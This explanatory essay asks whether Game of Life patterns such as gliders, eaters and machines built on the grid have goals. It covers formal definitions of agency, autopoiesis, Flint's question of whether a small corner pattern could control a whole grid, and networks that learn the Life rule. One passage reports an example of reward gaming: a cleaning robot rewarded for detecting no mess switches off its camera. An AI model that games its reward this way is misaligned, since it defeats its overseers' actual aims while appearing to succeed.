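A device description can include a program that works out the best move for a goal and makes it, since such a program also turns inputs into outputs. If the observer ignores computing time, describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that program to the description, however long the game lasts. For this reason, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to run. Dennett's chess example similarly depended on saving work as well as bits.

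### Every pattern has some goal

Any pattern can be rescued the way the eater was. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) study systems that take inputs and produce outputs, and treat an agent as trying to maximise the chance that some success happens at least once. They look for imagined surroundings and a definition of success that would make a system's behaviour optimal. Every system has at least one such pair. Some pair makes the behaviour the only optimal one exactly when the behaviour is deterministic, as everything in Life is.

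One half of the proof counts only the actual history as a success, the same trick that made the Life rule a maximiser. In a world where a system's first departure from its actual behaviour destroys all chance of success, a block would be a perfectly rational agent that "believes" it must stay exactly as it is. The formal proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). McGregor and colleagues call the result a no-go theorem "in a sense", because it rules out detecting agents merely by checking whether some goal fits. They admit that their framework can't yet determine which of the fitting goals is the better description, a question Orseau and colleagues try to answer with probabilities.

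Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system as well. They require a map from its internal states to beliefs about a hidden world. The beliefs don't have to be true, but they must update by Bayes' rule with each input, and the system must always take the best action given its beliefs. This approach requires complete knowledge of the system's inner workings, which is rare for physical systems but easy to get in Life.

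*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) applies a simpler kind of belief to systems that keep something within bounds. Here a belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities. The observer chooses a boundary around the system and a set $G$ of acceptable joint states of the system and its surroundings. The system is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ that the system and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. The theorem shows that an observer can then always interpret the system as having beliefs about its surroundings, updating those beliefs correctly, and acting so that its goal stays satisfied.

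For an eater, $G$ could be all the grids in which it is whole or recovering. $R$ could be the grids in which well-spaced gliders approach on the right diagonal with nothing else around, together with every stage of their collisions with the eater. The observer can say that a whole eater "believes" any gliders are on that diagonal, and that an eater in the middle of a collision "believes" a glider has just arrived. She can attribute only one, unchanging belief to an isolated block, which is that nothing will ever touch it.

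Virgo and colleagues make the same point with a doorstop, which holds a door open just by being there and so has a trivial model of the world. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. An eater is between the two, much closer to the doorstop. Asking how much a system's supposed beliefs depend on its state is therefore more informative than asking whether it has beliefs.

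### How much is up to the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An eater's goal could equally be to keep its shape, to be alone, or to clear one diagonal of gliders. Experiments can rule out some of these. If the engineer puts a block far from the eater, the eater will never be alone again, but it will still keep its shape and absorb gliders. However, no finite list of experiments rules out every alternative.

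That supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. The observer chooses the boundary, the contexts and the list of possible goals, but after that, whether the pattern passes depends only on the grid. Two observers who disagree about the eater can state their choices and run the same test.

The table lists the verdicts on each pattern. Krakovna and Kumar gave the verdicts on the block, the glider and the two eaters under "small target", and on the gun and the Turing machine under "new target". The other verdicts come from applying the definitions as described above.

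| Pattern | Reaches a small target despite disturbance | A small change gives it a new target | A goal predicts it better than a mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | No, except against certain debris | No | No |
| Glider | No | Yes, by the letter of the definition | No |
| Eater | Yes, for gliders on one diagonal | No; turning it only changes which gliders it stops | No, or borderline |
| Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Yes | Depends on its design | Probably |
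| Glider gun | Only if nothing gets in the way | Yes, by turning it | No |
| Turing machine that doubles a number | Only if nothing touches it | Yes, by changing its input | No |
| Chess machine | Yes against varied opponents, no against debris | Yes, by reversing its score | Yes |
| Random field settling into ash | Yes, unless the target must depend on the pattern | No | No |

The chess machine is fragile, but it is the only pattern here, except perhaps the mobile eater, with a good claim to being goal-directed under all three headings.

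Of the patterns that people are most tempted to call alive, the glider does worst on the tests above. In a talk to AI alignment researchers, *A relational theory of agency (and goals?)*, Baltieri (2023) asked whether a glider is an agent and listed it among systems that may or may not have goals. None of the tests gives a convincing yes, but they all test for a target or a useful prediction, and the best case for calling a glider an agent may be that it keeps remaking itself as it moves.

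## The glider as a self-maintaining individual

A glider's existence depends at every step on the cells around it. Some biologists and philosophers think goals begin with this kind of dependence, because nothing can be good or bad for a system unless it has an existence of its own to lose. A chess machine on the grid, by contrast, can lose every game it plays and keep running.

### A network that makes itself

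The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word *autopoiesis*, or self-making, for what they thought all living things have in common. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* breaks the idea into two conditions. A network of processes must produce the components that keep the same network running, and it must also build and maintain its own boundary. A bacterium meets both conditions because its chemical reactions make its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together to react. A car factory makes cars and relies on people to repair it, so it meets neither.

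A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because somebody turned the dial to 20, and a cold room does the thermostat no harm. But if a bacterium runs out of sugar, its reactions stop, its membrane fails and it ceases to exist. Sugar therefore seems to be good for the bacterium whatever anyone thinks. Basing goals on what a thing needs to keep existing would avoid a problem with the formal definitions of goals, which let an observer find a goal to fit any pattern.

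Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, insists that there can be no disembodied theory of life and that computer simulations "can only be a help, not a reconstitution". The studies that follow use the glider as a toy model, simple enough to work out in every detail.

### The glider's 352 processes

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, began this work with *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). He treats the Life rule as physics and each application of it as a chemical reaction, or process. A process takes the states of a cell and its eight neighbours and produces the cell's next state. It can bring the cell to life, kill it, keep it alive or keep it dead. One process depends on another if it uses a state the other produced.

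The five-step diagram of the glider near the start shows how this works. At step 0, the left-hand cell in the second row is dead and has three live neighbours, so it comes to life. It lives for only one step, but during that step it is one of the three live neighbours that bring the cell below it to life. Dead cells matter too, because if the dead cell to its left had been live at step 0, the first cell would have had four live neighbours and stayed dead. Beer therefore counts the 17 dead cells that touch the five live ones as part of the glider, and they form its boundary.

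In empty space the glider's shape returns every four steps, so the dependencies form a closed loop. Near other patterns, what happens at the boundary also depends on cells outside the glider. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) gives the complete network, which covers these cases too. It has 352 processes and 5,912 dependencies. The glider has sixteen forms, because each of its two shapes has a mirror image and can face four ways, and 16 forms times 22 cells gives the 352 processes. Thirty-two of them contribute nothing to the rest of the network, and the paper describes these as waste that the glider sheds.

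They then threw away the positions of the processes and kept only the list of which processes depend on which. From that list, an algorithm fitted the pieces back together and recovered all sixteen forms. The network of dependencies is therefore enough to determine the glider's shape.

Even a simple pattern in Life can be a closed network, however. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, works out the same kind of network for a block, whose cells keep one another alive and keep the cells around them dead. He finds that a block can survive an encounter with its surroundings only by staying as it is, while a glider has several ways to survive.

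### What a glider can survive

Twenty-four cells surround the glider and its boundary, and each can be live or dead. Beer and his co-authors sort the settings of these cells that a glider survives into six classes by how they change the glider. The result is a graph whose points are the glider's sixteen forms and whose arrows are the disturbances it survives. Some of these disturbances leave the glider on course, while others turn it or reverse its direction. Maturana and Varela called the full set of interactions that a system can survive its "cognitive domain".

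The ring has $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, possible settings. If every cell beyond the ring is dead, one of the glider's two shapes survives one step in 72,440 of these settings, and the other survives in 22,496. Of the 72,440, only 4,458 still have a glider after a second step and 2,241 after more than ten, because the live cells in the ring keep changing and so does their effect on the glider. The glider also changes those cells. Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, maps how a glider and its surroundings affect each other on grids small enough to study completely, and works out every possible life of a glider there.

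The 2024 study adds an outer ring of 32 cells. A moving glider takes over some cells from the inner ring, and the outer ring helps determine the states those cells will have. The glider's 22 cells and the two rings total 78 cells, with $2^{78}$ possible settings.

| What the 78 cells hold | Number of settings |
|---|---|
| A central glider that will survive the next step | 183,360,743,800,832 |
| A central glider that is about to perish | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |
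| No central glider | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |

The glider survives in about 0.13 per cent of the settings that contain it. Its own network determines which settings it can survive. With simulated cells, by contrast, the modeller normally chooses the chemical level below which a cell counts as dead.

The count gives every setting equal weight, so it does not give the chance that a glider in an ordinary Life history will survive. In a typical setting, about 28 of the 56 cells around the glider are live, as at the start of a random field in which half the cells are live. In Beer's simulations of random starts, almost all the gliders that occur by chance at step 0 perish at once. But Life fields thin out over time. On a wrapped grid of 100 by 100 cells, starts with between 15 and 60 per cent of cells live end up with about 2.9 per cent live on average. At that density, 56 cells would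 contain one or two live ones.

Gliders do much better once the field has thinned. In most of these simulations their numbers rose until about step 60, then fell slowly over several thousand steps. Nearly all the gliders present at step 1 had only just formed, so those present at the start contributed very little to the later population. In an empty region, a glider is certain to survive the next step.

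The figure of 0.13 per cent also depends on a strict definition of survival. Beer and his co-authors count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its network, even if a glider appears in the same place immediately afterwards. They acknowledge that a more lenient observer would draw the line elsewhere. By their standard, an eater is destroyed every time it absorbs a glider, and a new eater forms four steps later. Most people would say that the eater survived, so even limits that come from within a pattern depend partly on what an observer counts as the same pattern.

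### Conditions of survival and the pursuit of them

The conditions under which a glider survives can be stated exactly, but nothing in the glider acts to bring them about. A glider heading for a block keeps going until it hits the block. Some disturbances change a glider's direction, but they can turn it towards danger as easily as away from it. The glider fails the test of robustness for much the same reason.

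Thompson (2011) argues that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient. Chemists can make small bubbles that produce their own membranes and repair ruptures, yet these lack the flexible behaviour of the simplest microbes. Barrett makes a related objection, that if staying in existence is the only standard of value, all the states a system can survive are equally good. By that standard, a glider with a thousand empty cells ahead of it would be no better off than one with ten.

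The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed adding *adaptivity* to autopoiesis. By his definition, which Gaul quotes, an adaptive system can tell tendencies that take it towards the limits of its survival from those that take it away from them, and can act to turn the first kind into the second. A bacterium that swims away from poison seems to do this.

Beer and his co-authors point out that a glider could not detect its limits even in principle. Its next state depends on its own cells and the inner ring, but its survival can also depend on the outer ring, which does not affect those cells until later. They add that this alone would not rule out adaptivity. Earlier simulations had shown that an agent can stay alive by responding to a reliable sign of danger without sensing the limits themselves, though such behaviour may be more fragile. The glider, however, has no response to danger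 that tends to keep it safe.

Gaul has a more sweeping objection to Di Paolo. Gaul argues that the limits of a whole system's survival already reflect everything it can do, so it can do nothing further to change where it stands in relation to them. A bacterium that escapes poison was on a path of escape from the start. Gaul concludes that adaptivity is only a kind of behaviour that observers pick out.

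Varying the conditions answers this objection, as it answered the claim that nothing on a deterministic grid can avoid anything. If a bacterium swims away from poison wherever an experimenter puts the poison, its movements depend on the poison's location. A glider flies straight on wherever the experimenter puts the block, so it isn't responding to the block.

Gaul treats "good" and "bad" as descriptions of how a system behaves. Low nutrients are bad for the bacterium *E. coli* because it avoids them, as injury is for people. He thinks a glider has a kind of perspective, since its network sorts surroundings into classes by how it responds to them. But a glider avoids nothing, so by his account it is hard to see how anything, including its own destruction, could be bad for it. The conditions for its survival matter to people who study it and would matter to a pattern that acted to meet them.

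### Kiefer's argument about simulated agents

Suppose someone built a Life pattern that detected approaching debris, moved out of the way and repaired its own parts. Even this pattern might not want to survive. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, a paper on whether artificial intelligence could share human values, Kiefer (2025) argues that an agent simulated on an ordinary digital computer cannot value anything.

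Kiefer begins by contrasting knowledge with desire. Knowledge can exist in many materials, because almost any lasting mark can store information if there is a suitable way to read it, but a desire has to produce action from within. He argues that in living things, small random fluctuations in the body combine to drive larger-scale behaviour, within limits set by the body's structure. He describes this as maximising entropy under constraints, where entropy is roughly a measure of how many possibilities remain open.

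Designers of a digital computer, by contrast, make sure that a memory cell counts as 0 or 1 despite the jitter of its electrons, because too much jitter would crash the program. Kiefer compares the computer to a sign made of flaming letters. The message depends on the shape of the letters, and any other source of light would carry it as well as fire does. He thinks genuine motivation requires cognition that is inseparable from the physical processes underneath it, so that the software survives only as long as the hardware does.

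Kiefer sees reward hacking as a symptom of what simulated agents lack. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its sensors register no mess may switch off its camera. People also chase rewards in self-defeating ways, as addicts do, but Kiefer says they can have reasons to stop, whereas an agent built only to maximise a reward has none.

On this argument, no pattern on a laptop's Life grid has any motivation, however elaborate it is. The laptop's heat and electrical noise do not affect what the cells do. A pattern of counters on a table has no motivation either, since a person's hand supplies all the movement. Even a bacterium simulated down to the last molecule would have no more motivation than a glider.

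Kiefer weakens this verdict in a footnote. He grants that our own universe might be a simulation, and says his argument would still support distinguishing living beings from simulations inside it. If so, being run by a program does not by itself prevent something from being alive. Someone who treats the Life rule as the physics of its own universe, as Beer does, can ask which patterns are inseparable from *that* physics.

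The glider then does surprisingly well. It has no program that an engineer could copy onto another machine, and any change to its network is a change to its cells. The chess machine does badly, because its program is a string of symbols that could run just as well on a laptop. Tests of behaviour gave nearly the opposite result, favouring the chess machine.

Even so, a glider does not meet Kiefer's requirement that a living thing make use of fluctuations. Life's determinism does not by itself rule out meeting it, since he says it makes little difference whether fluctuations are truly random or only too complicated to follow. But a glider has no finer parts whose fluctuations could drive it, and irregularities in its surroundings usually destroy it. One stray cell can wreck the large machines too. Nobody has built a Life pattern whose large-scale behaviour makes use of small-scale disorder.

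Another of Kiefer's arguments fails for Life. He says that a simulation's program is a "transcendent law" that no agent inside it can ever rationally change, while living things can revise even deep drives. No pattern can change the Life rule, but the rule contains no drives. A chess machine stores its scoring method on its tape, and an engineer could add parts that let the machine rewrite the tape. It would do so only if its current program led it to, but people also start from their existing desires when they try to change them. Kiefer replies that an openness to change, rooted in entropy, also moves people, which returns to his claim about fluctuations.

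That claim is difficult to test. If an engineer replaced a program's random numbers with noise from its hardware, the program might behave much as before. Kiefer would count this as only a first step towards the kind of computing he has in mind, because in living things such variability pervades the whole system. He also uses a fire as a pure illustration of life in its most basic sense, and accepts that by his account plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings. These results are odd if the aim is to know what a system will try to do. A person playing against the chess machine will do better by assuming that it is trying to win, whether or not its gliders have the right relation to heat.

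Whatever Kiefer's verdict on it, a self-protecting Life pattern would have to control a region much larger than itself to survive for long. Debris can arrive from any direction, and by the time it touches the pattern, it may be too late to respond.

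## Whether a small pattern can steer the whole grid

An engineer could put an agent into Life in two ways. She could build a computer from guns and gliders and have it simulate a separate world, such as a house with a robot in it. The robot might tidy the house well, but nothing it did would move a block just outside the computer. Or she could build an agent whose surroundings are the grid itself, with some parts that respond to nearby debris and others that build or destroy nearby patterns.

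Life can run any program, so the first kind of agent is possible if some program can be an agent and nothing disturbs the computer. This doesn't settle whether the second kind is possible. Mitchell Porter made a similar distinction in a comment on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (Flint, 2021). He wrote that stable circuits are enough for an artificial intelligence to exist, but that one that shapes a random environment also needs a physics that allows observation and manipulation.

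### Flint's control question

Flint, who also proposed the definition of an optimising system, imagines a Life grid of $10^{30}$ by $10^{30}$ cells. An engineer chooses the state of every cell in a $10^{20}$ by $10^{20}$ square in one corner before seeing the other cells, which start live or dead at random. The control question is whether she can choose the corner so that the whole grid resembles a giant smiley face after $10^{60}$ steps.

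Her corner contains one in every $10^{20}$ of the grid's cells. Influence can cross the grid in $10^{30}$ steps, but a single machine that dealt with one cell per step would need the full time limit of $10^{60}$ steps to cover it, and machines that work by firing gliders are much slower. A successful pattern would therefore probably have to build more machines as it spread.

No small pattern can steer the whole grid for every possible arrangement of the other cells. Richard Kennaway pointed out that the rest of the grid might be empty except for a copy of the engineer's corner, rotated by half a turn, in the opposite corner. The rule treats all directions alike, so the grid would keep this symmetry and could never become a face with its eyes above its mouth. Charlie Steiner described a simpler obstacle, which is another agent on the grid trying to draw a frown. Flint therefore asks only for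 a pattern that works for at least 99 per cent of random fields, and in an appendix he says he would accept 1 per cent.

The engineer can't aim at just any target either. Her corner has $2^{10^{40}}$ possible starting states and the grid has $2^{10^{60}}$ possible final states. Once the random cells are fixed, each corner leads to exactly one final grid, so she can reach at most a fraction

$$\frac{2^{10^{40}}}{2^{10^{60}}} = 2^{-(10^{60}-10^{40})}$$

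of them. Other grids are out of reach because no earlier grid leads to them. Flint's remedy is to accept a final grid that is merely close to the target and to choose a target with a short description.

She needs both parts of this remedy. Suppose a grid counts as close if at most 1 per cent of its cells are wrong. Counting the possible sets of wrong cells, as with Dennett's noisy dots, gives about $2^{0.08 \times 10^{60}}$ grids close to any one target. Even if every corner pattern led to a different grid, together they would come close to only a vanishingly small share of all targets. A smiley face may still be possible, because a few numbers specify its circles and mouth, and a program that draws it would easily fit in the corner.

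### What the random cells turn into

Oscar Cunningham, a mathematically minded Life enthusiast, reported in the comments that hobbyists agreed the random part would quickly settle into ash surrounding the engineer's pattern.

He also estimated whether a rival machine might appear by chance. A particular pattern of $n$ cells has a 1 in $2^n$ chance of appearing at a given place in a random field. A field of $A$ cells has about $A$ places for it, so the expected number of copies is $A/2^n$, which is at least one when $n$ is at most $\log_2 A$.

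Cunningham put the limit at 398 cells, but he had taken the grid to be $10^{60}$ cells on a side. With Flint's side of $10^{30}$, the area is $10^{60}$ and the limit is

$$\log_2 10^{60} \approx 199.$$

The engineer should expect the random part to contain any given pattern that fits in a 14 by 14 square, but not any given pattern much larger than that. Even Rendell's first Turing machine takes up 2,720,000 cells, so nearly every random field contains no ready-made rivals. Requiring success in only 99 per cent of fields therefore answers Kennaway's objection.

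Smaller patterns can still grow into troublesome ones. A commenter suggested that such a large field would contain glider guns, which would stir up the ash again. Cunningham replied that the debris they cause destroys most of these guns, while the rest fire until an eater blocks their stream. A machine clearing the ash might remove that eater and release the stream towards itself.

### Attempts to clear the ash

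A glider that hits a piece of ash may delete it, or may set off a reaction that leaves more debris and throws out new gliders. A cleaning machine makes progress only if it removes more debris than it adds on average.

By early 2015, a hobbyist called itaibn had tested the simplest method, in a forum thread titled *Life inside the game of life*. itaibn filled long diagonal strips with random cells, ran them until they settled, and fired gliders at them along a single lane. With one glider every 200 or 1,000 steps, the stream seemed to bore through, in some runs for 10,000 cells, but it did not with one every 30 or 100 steps. At intervals of 200 steps, each extra cell of path took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 steps. The results varied a lot from run to run, and itaibn did no statistical tests.

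A path one glider wide is too narrow for building anything at the other end. Alternating between two neighbouring lanes seemed at first to widen the path, but itaibn later reported that this doesn't work. One danger is what hobbyists call a crystal, a regular growth that arriving gliders extend back towards the gun that fires them.

In 2021 Cunningham fired gliders slowly along twenty neighbouring lanes, hoping to carve a path twenty cells wide. He described the result as a "stalagmite of ash", which another commenter recognised from trying the same thing with guns.

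That July, Andrew Wade, who built Gemini, took up the problem in *Clearing Ash*, posting as mscibing. He first tried sending a small volley of gliders along the edge of the ash to remove objects from it. If the leading glider came out intact on the far side, the next volley would move slightly inwards. If not, it would start much further back, in case the collision had made the ash spread. The volleys caused too many explosions. Some cleared the debris left by one particular small pattern in one orientation but were hopeless on anything else.

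Wade had much better results from scanning the ash in rows, roughly as an old television drew its picture. Each probe is a group of gliders that collides with whatever is at the next spot and returns a single bit. The bit doesn't identify what the probe hit, but it determines whether the machine carries on or backs off and clears the same ground again. If a probe hits a toad, a small oscillator, the resulting explosion triggers a retreat.

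Dave Greene, another hobbyist, later told Flint that experiments from October 2021 had made a working cleaner look much more likely, though nobody had fully proved the method. He thought it might draw the face, very slowly, more than 99 per cent of the time. In the summer of 2026, a post in *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, a thread on the same hobbyist forum, still mentioned a search for groups of spaceships that clear ash, so the problem appears to be open.

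A success rate of 99 per cent is hard to achieve on a grid with $10^{60}$ cells. If a single accident could end the attempt, the chance of one would have to be below 1 in $10^{62}$ for each cell. According to a reply in the older thread, no method can be foolproof, because someone could design debris that falsely signals that the ground is clear. The engineer's best hope is to build cleaners that copy themselves. The same reply notes that their numbers would grow only if they failed less than half the time, and the survivors could then clean up after the ones that failed.

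The machines would also have to withstand, with little warning, the gliders they release as they work. Through empty parts of the grid, no signal can reach a point ahead of a glider heading there. Cunningham explained that a signal carried by lightweight spaceships has to go across and then down, so it arrives at the same time as a glider that took the diagonal. Signals can travel faster through cells that are already live, but the engineer would have to lay such a track in advance, and one stray glider could break it.

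### Targets that no machine can build

Even a perfect cleaner could not produce every simple picture, because there are patterns that nothing can build. Ville Salo and Ilkka Törmä, mathematicians at the University of Turku, showed in *Gardens of Eden in the Game of Life* (2019) that a general method can decide whether a grid with finitely many live cells has any predecessor. But in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (2023), they proved that no such method exists for patterns that repeat endlessly across the grid, by designing patterns whose predecessors encode the solutions to any tiling problem.

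One of Flint's readers wondered whether the engineer could start from the finished face and work back to her corner. Flint replied that finding a predecessor is hard in general but often easy in practice. Another commenter said that existing programs can go back only a few steps. Working backwards would help little, because it gives a state for the whole grid and the engineer can set only her corner.

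Salo and Törmä also found a patch of a still life, 28 cells by 22, that they call *kynnös* in their 2022 paper *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* If the patch is on the grid at one step, it must have been in the same place at the step before, and so on back to the start. A well-aimed glider can destroy it, but no collision can create it. The smallest still life that contains it has 306 live cells. It is much too large to expect in the random part of Flint's grid, so an engineer who wanted a face made of kynnös could use only the kynnös she had put in her corner.

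Another of Flint's commenters thought the whole question depended on whether anyone could build a wall that protects everything behind it. No influence can pass through a thick enough ring of kynnös without permanently damaging it. The engineer could put such a ring in her corner at the start, but her machines could not repair it or extend it as they spread.

In September 2026, Gan, Li and Zhu went further in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*. They found two patterns that can each appear on grids with arbitrarily long histories, but never on the same such grid, however far apart they are. If the first pattern is on the grid, it was also there two steps earlier, four steps earlier and so on. The earlier grids must also have contained a vertical strip three cells wide, with its cells in a fixed arrangement, that is longer at both ends the further back one looks. The second pattern is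 the first rotated 90 degrees, so its strip is horizontal. If both patterns were on the same grid, their strips would cross at some earlier step, and some cell would have to be both live and dead. The proof relies partly on computer checks of how the strips grow.

Neither limit affects a face made of blocks, which gliders can build wherever they have enough empty space.

### Control in a reversible world

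Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, doubted that Life was the best setting for Flint's question and pointed to a property called physical universality, which Dominik Janzing introduced in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* (2010). A function can assign a new pattern to each pattern that a finite region of the grid could hold. In a physically universal automaton, for every such region and function, some arrangement of the cells outside the region will replace whatever is inside with the pattern assigned to it. Ordinary universality requires only that a machine can transform symbols on its own tape in this way.

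Life isn't physically universal. Suppose a five-by-five square is either empty or has one live cell in the middle. The live cell dies at the next step, and no other cell changes because of it. If the surroundings are the same in both cases, the two grids are therefore identical one step later, so no machine outside the square can produce a block when the square starts empty and an empty square when it starts with the live cell.

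The same reasoning applies to other automata. According to *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface* (2018), Luke Schaeffer observed that only reversible automata, in which every grid has exactly one predecessor, can be physically universal. Janzing had left open whether any physically universal automata exist. Schaeffer constructed a two-dimensional one in 2014, and Salo and Törmä constructed a one-dimensional one in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2015). Schaeffer's automaton is close to a model of colliding billiard balls. *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?* (2017) notes that his proof relies heavily on particles that travel freely along diagonals.

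Physical universality would not give Flint's engineer what she wants, because it allows the controlling machine to be far larger than the region it controls. Reversibility would make her task impossible, because once her corner is fixed, a reversible rule always turns different random fields into different final grids. There are $2^{10^{60}-10^{40}}$ random fields but only about $2^{0.08 \times 10^{60}}$ grids that match the face to within 1 per cent, so almost every field must lead to a grid that does not match.

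Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, wrote in the comments that in a reversible world the task must be impossible on average, and that a pattern can succeed only if its surroundings are special in some way, such as being sparse. The known laws of physics are reversible at the smallest scale, so people can tidy one place only by moving the disorder somewhere else. In Life, by contrast, two different patches of ash can both turn into the same empty patch. This loss of information, which prevents Life from being physically universal, makes a cleaner possible.

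Life also differs from our world in having no scarce resources. A gun, for example, never needs fuel. Christiano thought it would be better to study a simple rule that is reversible and conserves something like energy. Cunningham suggested one called Critters, in which a self-copying machine would have to find resources.

### Would the pattern have to be intelligent?

Flint proposed the control question to introduce what he calls the AI hypothesis. The hypothesis is that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action recognisably like an AI's. An exploding star also affects a vast region, so he requires that the pattern be able to arrange its surroundings into an arbitrary simple shape. He also suggests defining AI by this kind of influence, because a Life pattern has no obvious inputs and outputs from which to measure its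 intelligence.

The commenter itaibn0 objected that the pattern may need very little intelligence, even if the engineer who designs it needs a great deal. A random field is much the same everywhere, so a method that clears one part of the ash should clear all of it, and she can build that method in from the start. Flint answered that matter is also spread roughly evenly through our universe, yet reshaping it seems to require something like an AI. itaibn0 replied that the universe is even only at the largest scales. At smaller scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable because it can cope with such variety. Ash has no comparable structure between the small debris and the uniform field.

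Kosoy objected that the rule and the odds for the random cells are simple and known in advance. In her view, an AI would be something that could reach the goal while also having to learn the rule or find regularities in the starting cells. Richard Ngo noted that Flint's definition groups bacteria and trees with humans, since they also start small and spread, although only some of these are intelligent. Flint accepted the grouping because he was interested in how such things reshape their surroundings.

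Wade's method is a useful test of the AI hypothesis. A machine that used it to clear the grid and then drew the face would detect one bit at a time and either continue or back off, with every response fixed in advance. If that counts as cognition, a thermostat's switching probably does too. If such a machine works, either the AI hypothesis is false in Life or "recognisably like an AI's" requires very little.

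We would still have more reason to attribute a goal to this machine than to any pattern engineers have built so far. It would reach nearly the same final grid from almost every random field, and a different drawing program on its tape would make it produce a frown. Its goal would concern the grid itself, unlike the chess machine's. Designing the machine would take intelligence, but it would not have to learn anything or understand what a face is.

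### Conway's forecast

Flint's engineer chooses every cell of her corner. In *Winning Ways*, Conway and his co-authors wrote that intelligent, self-reproducing animals would probably emerge without an engineer if a large enough Life space started in a random state and ran for a long time.

Poundstone's figure for the size of a self-reproducing pattern is $10^{13}$ cells. For a particular machine of that size to appear ready-made, the random field would need about $2^{10^{13}}$ cells. That number has some three trillion digits, while the number of cells in Flint's grid has 61. Even on an infinite random grid, a machine surrounded by ash can't multiply unless it can clear the ash away, so Conway's forecast depends on the same unsolved problem as Flint's question.

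Smaller patterns might instead evolve into more capable ones. A contributor to *Life inside the game of life* argued that living things exploit the structure of their non-living surroundings, whereas the replicators hobbyists imagine would clear their surroundings and copy themselves into empty space. Evolution also needs copying errors that leave some copies working, but in the machines engineers have built so far, one wrong cell often stops the whole machine.

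## Language models as rules and simulated characters as patterns

Every Life pattern described so far runs on a rule that Conway wrote down. A neural network can also learn the rule from examples of how grids change, much as a language model learns from examples how text continues.

### Learning the rule from examples

An engineer can train a neural network to predict the next Life grid from the current one, adjusting its weights only according to how many cells it got wrong. Lucas, Dockhorn and colleagues (2019), in *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning*, made this task easy by training learners to predict one cell's next state from that cell and its eight neighbours. One step of a 30 by 30 grid then supplies 900 examples, compared with one if the learner predicts the whole grid at once. A look-up table, a decision tree and a small neural network all learned Life perfectly from a few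 steps.

A few steps are enough because nine cells have only 512 arrangements. In a random grid with half its cells live, a 30 by 30 field contains all but roughly 90 of them, and ten such fields together almost certainly contain them all.

The rule also fits into a very small network. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) represents one step of Life with 23 adjustable numbers. To see how that is possible, let $s = 2N + c$, where $c$ is again the cell's state and $N$ its number of live neighbours. The cell will be live at the next step exactly when $s$ is 5, 6 or 7. The network can therefore compute

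$$1.5 - \max(0,\, s-6) - \max(0,\, 6-s)$$

and predict a live cell whenever the result is positive. Each of the two maxima needs nine weights and a constant, and combining them takes two more weights and another constant, which makes 23.

Training doesn't find such settings as easily as this suggests. Networks are usually built from functions that only rise, but Life requires one that rises at three neighbours and falls at four. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) recommends polynomials, which makes sense because $2-(s-6)^2$ is positive at 5, 6 and 7 and at no other whole number.

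### A chess player that nobody trained

Once the network matches Life's rule on all 512 arrangements, the engineer gives it a grid containing the chess machine that Dennett imagined and feeds each predicted grid back in as the next input. The resulting sequence of grids is exactly the one the rule would produce, so the machine plays chess.

Training never rewarded the network for winning. The training grids were random, so they contained no chess machine and probably not even a working gun. The machine's goal came from the starting grid. If the engineer reverses the score on the machine's tape, the same network will run a player that tries to lose.

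The thought experiment depends on the network being perfect. In *LifeGPT*, Berkovich and Buehler (2024) came close with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Their model read a 32 by 32 grid as one long line of text and wrote out the next grid one cell at a time, without built-in information about which cells touch. After training on 10,000 pairs of grids, it got at least 99.9 per cent of the cells right. But when they fed its output back in, three of their ten test patterns eventually diverged from the correct sequence of grids. For the R pentomino, the model got a single cell wrong in the fifth grid, and the error then spread.

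Their grids were far too small for a universal machine, which would need much better accuracy. Rendell's covers about 160 million cells, so a network that got one cell in a billion wrong would corrupt it about once every six steps. Accuracy also depended on the training grids. An earlier version of LifeGPT, trained only on grids about half full, got fewer than 80 per cent of the cells right on some sparser ones. Its training data had too few dead cells with exactly three live neighbours in mostly empty surroundings for it to learn when a cell comes to life.

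A player can sometimes do well with a faulty predictor. Lucas and colleagues turned Life into a game by letting a player flip one cell per step and counting the live cells as the score. The player tries to keep as many cells alive as possible in one version and to kill them all in the other. A planning program uses a learned table to predict the results of different sequences of moves and keeps the best sequence it finds. The same table can serve both players, so Lucas and colleagues compare learning it to learning the laws of physics "independently of the actors in an environment". Errors in the table do no harm unless they change which move looks best. Errors can damage the chess machine directly, because the faulty predictor is producing the machine itself.

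### GPT-3 as a law for text

*Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, then working at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared language models to physics and to Life. Its main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The original GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token, with no further training to be helpful. ChatGPT came out almost three months after the essay, and few people now use a model like the one it describes.

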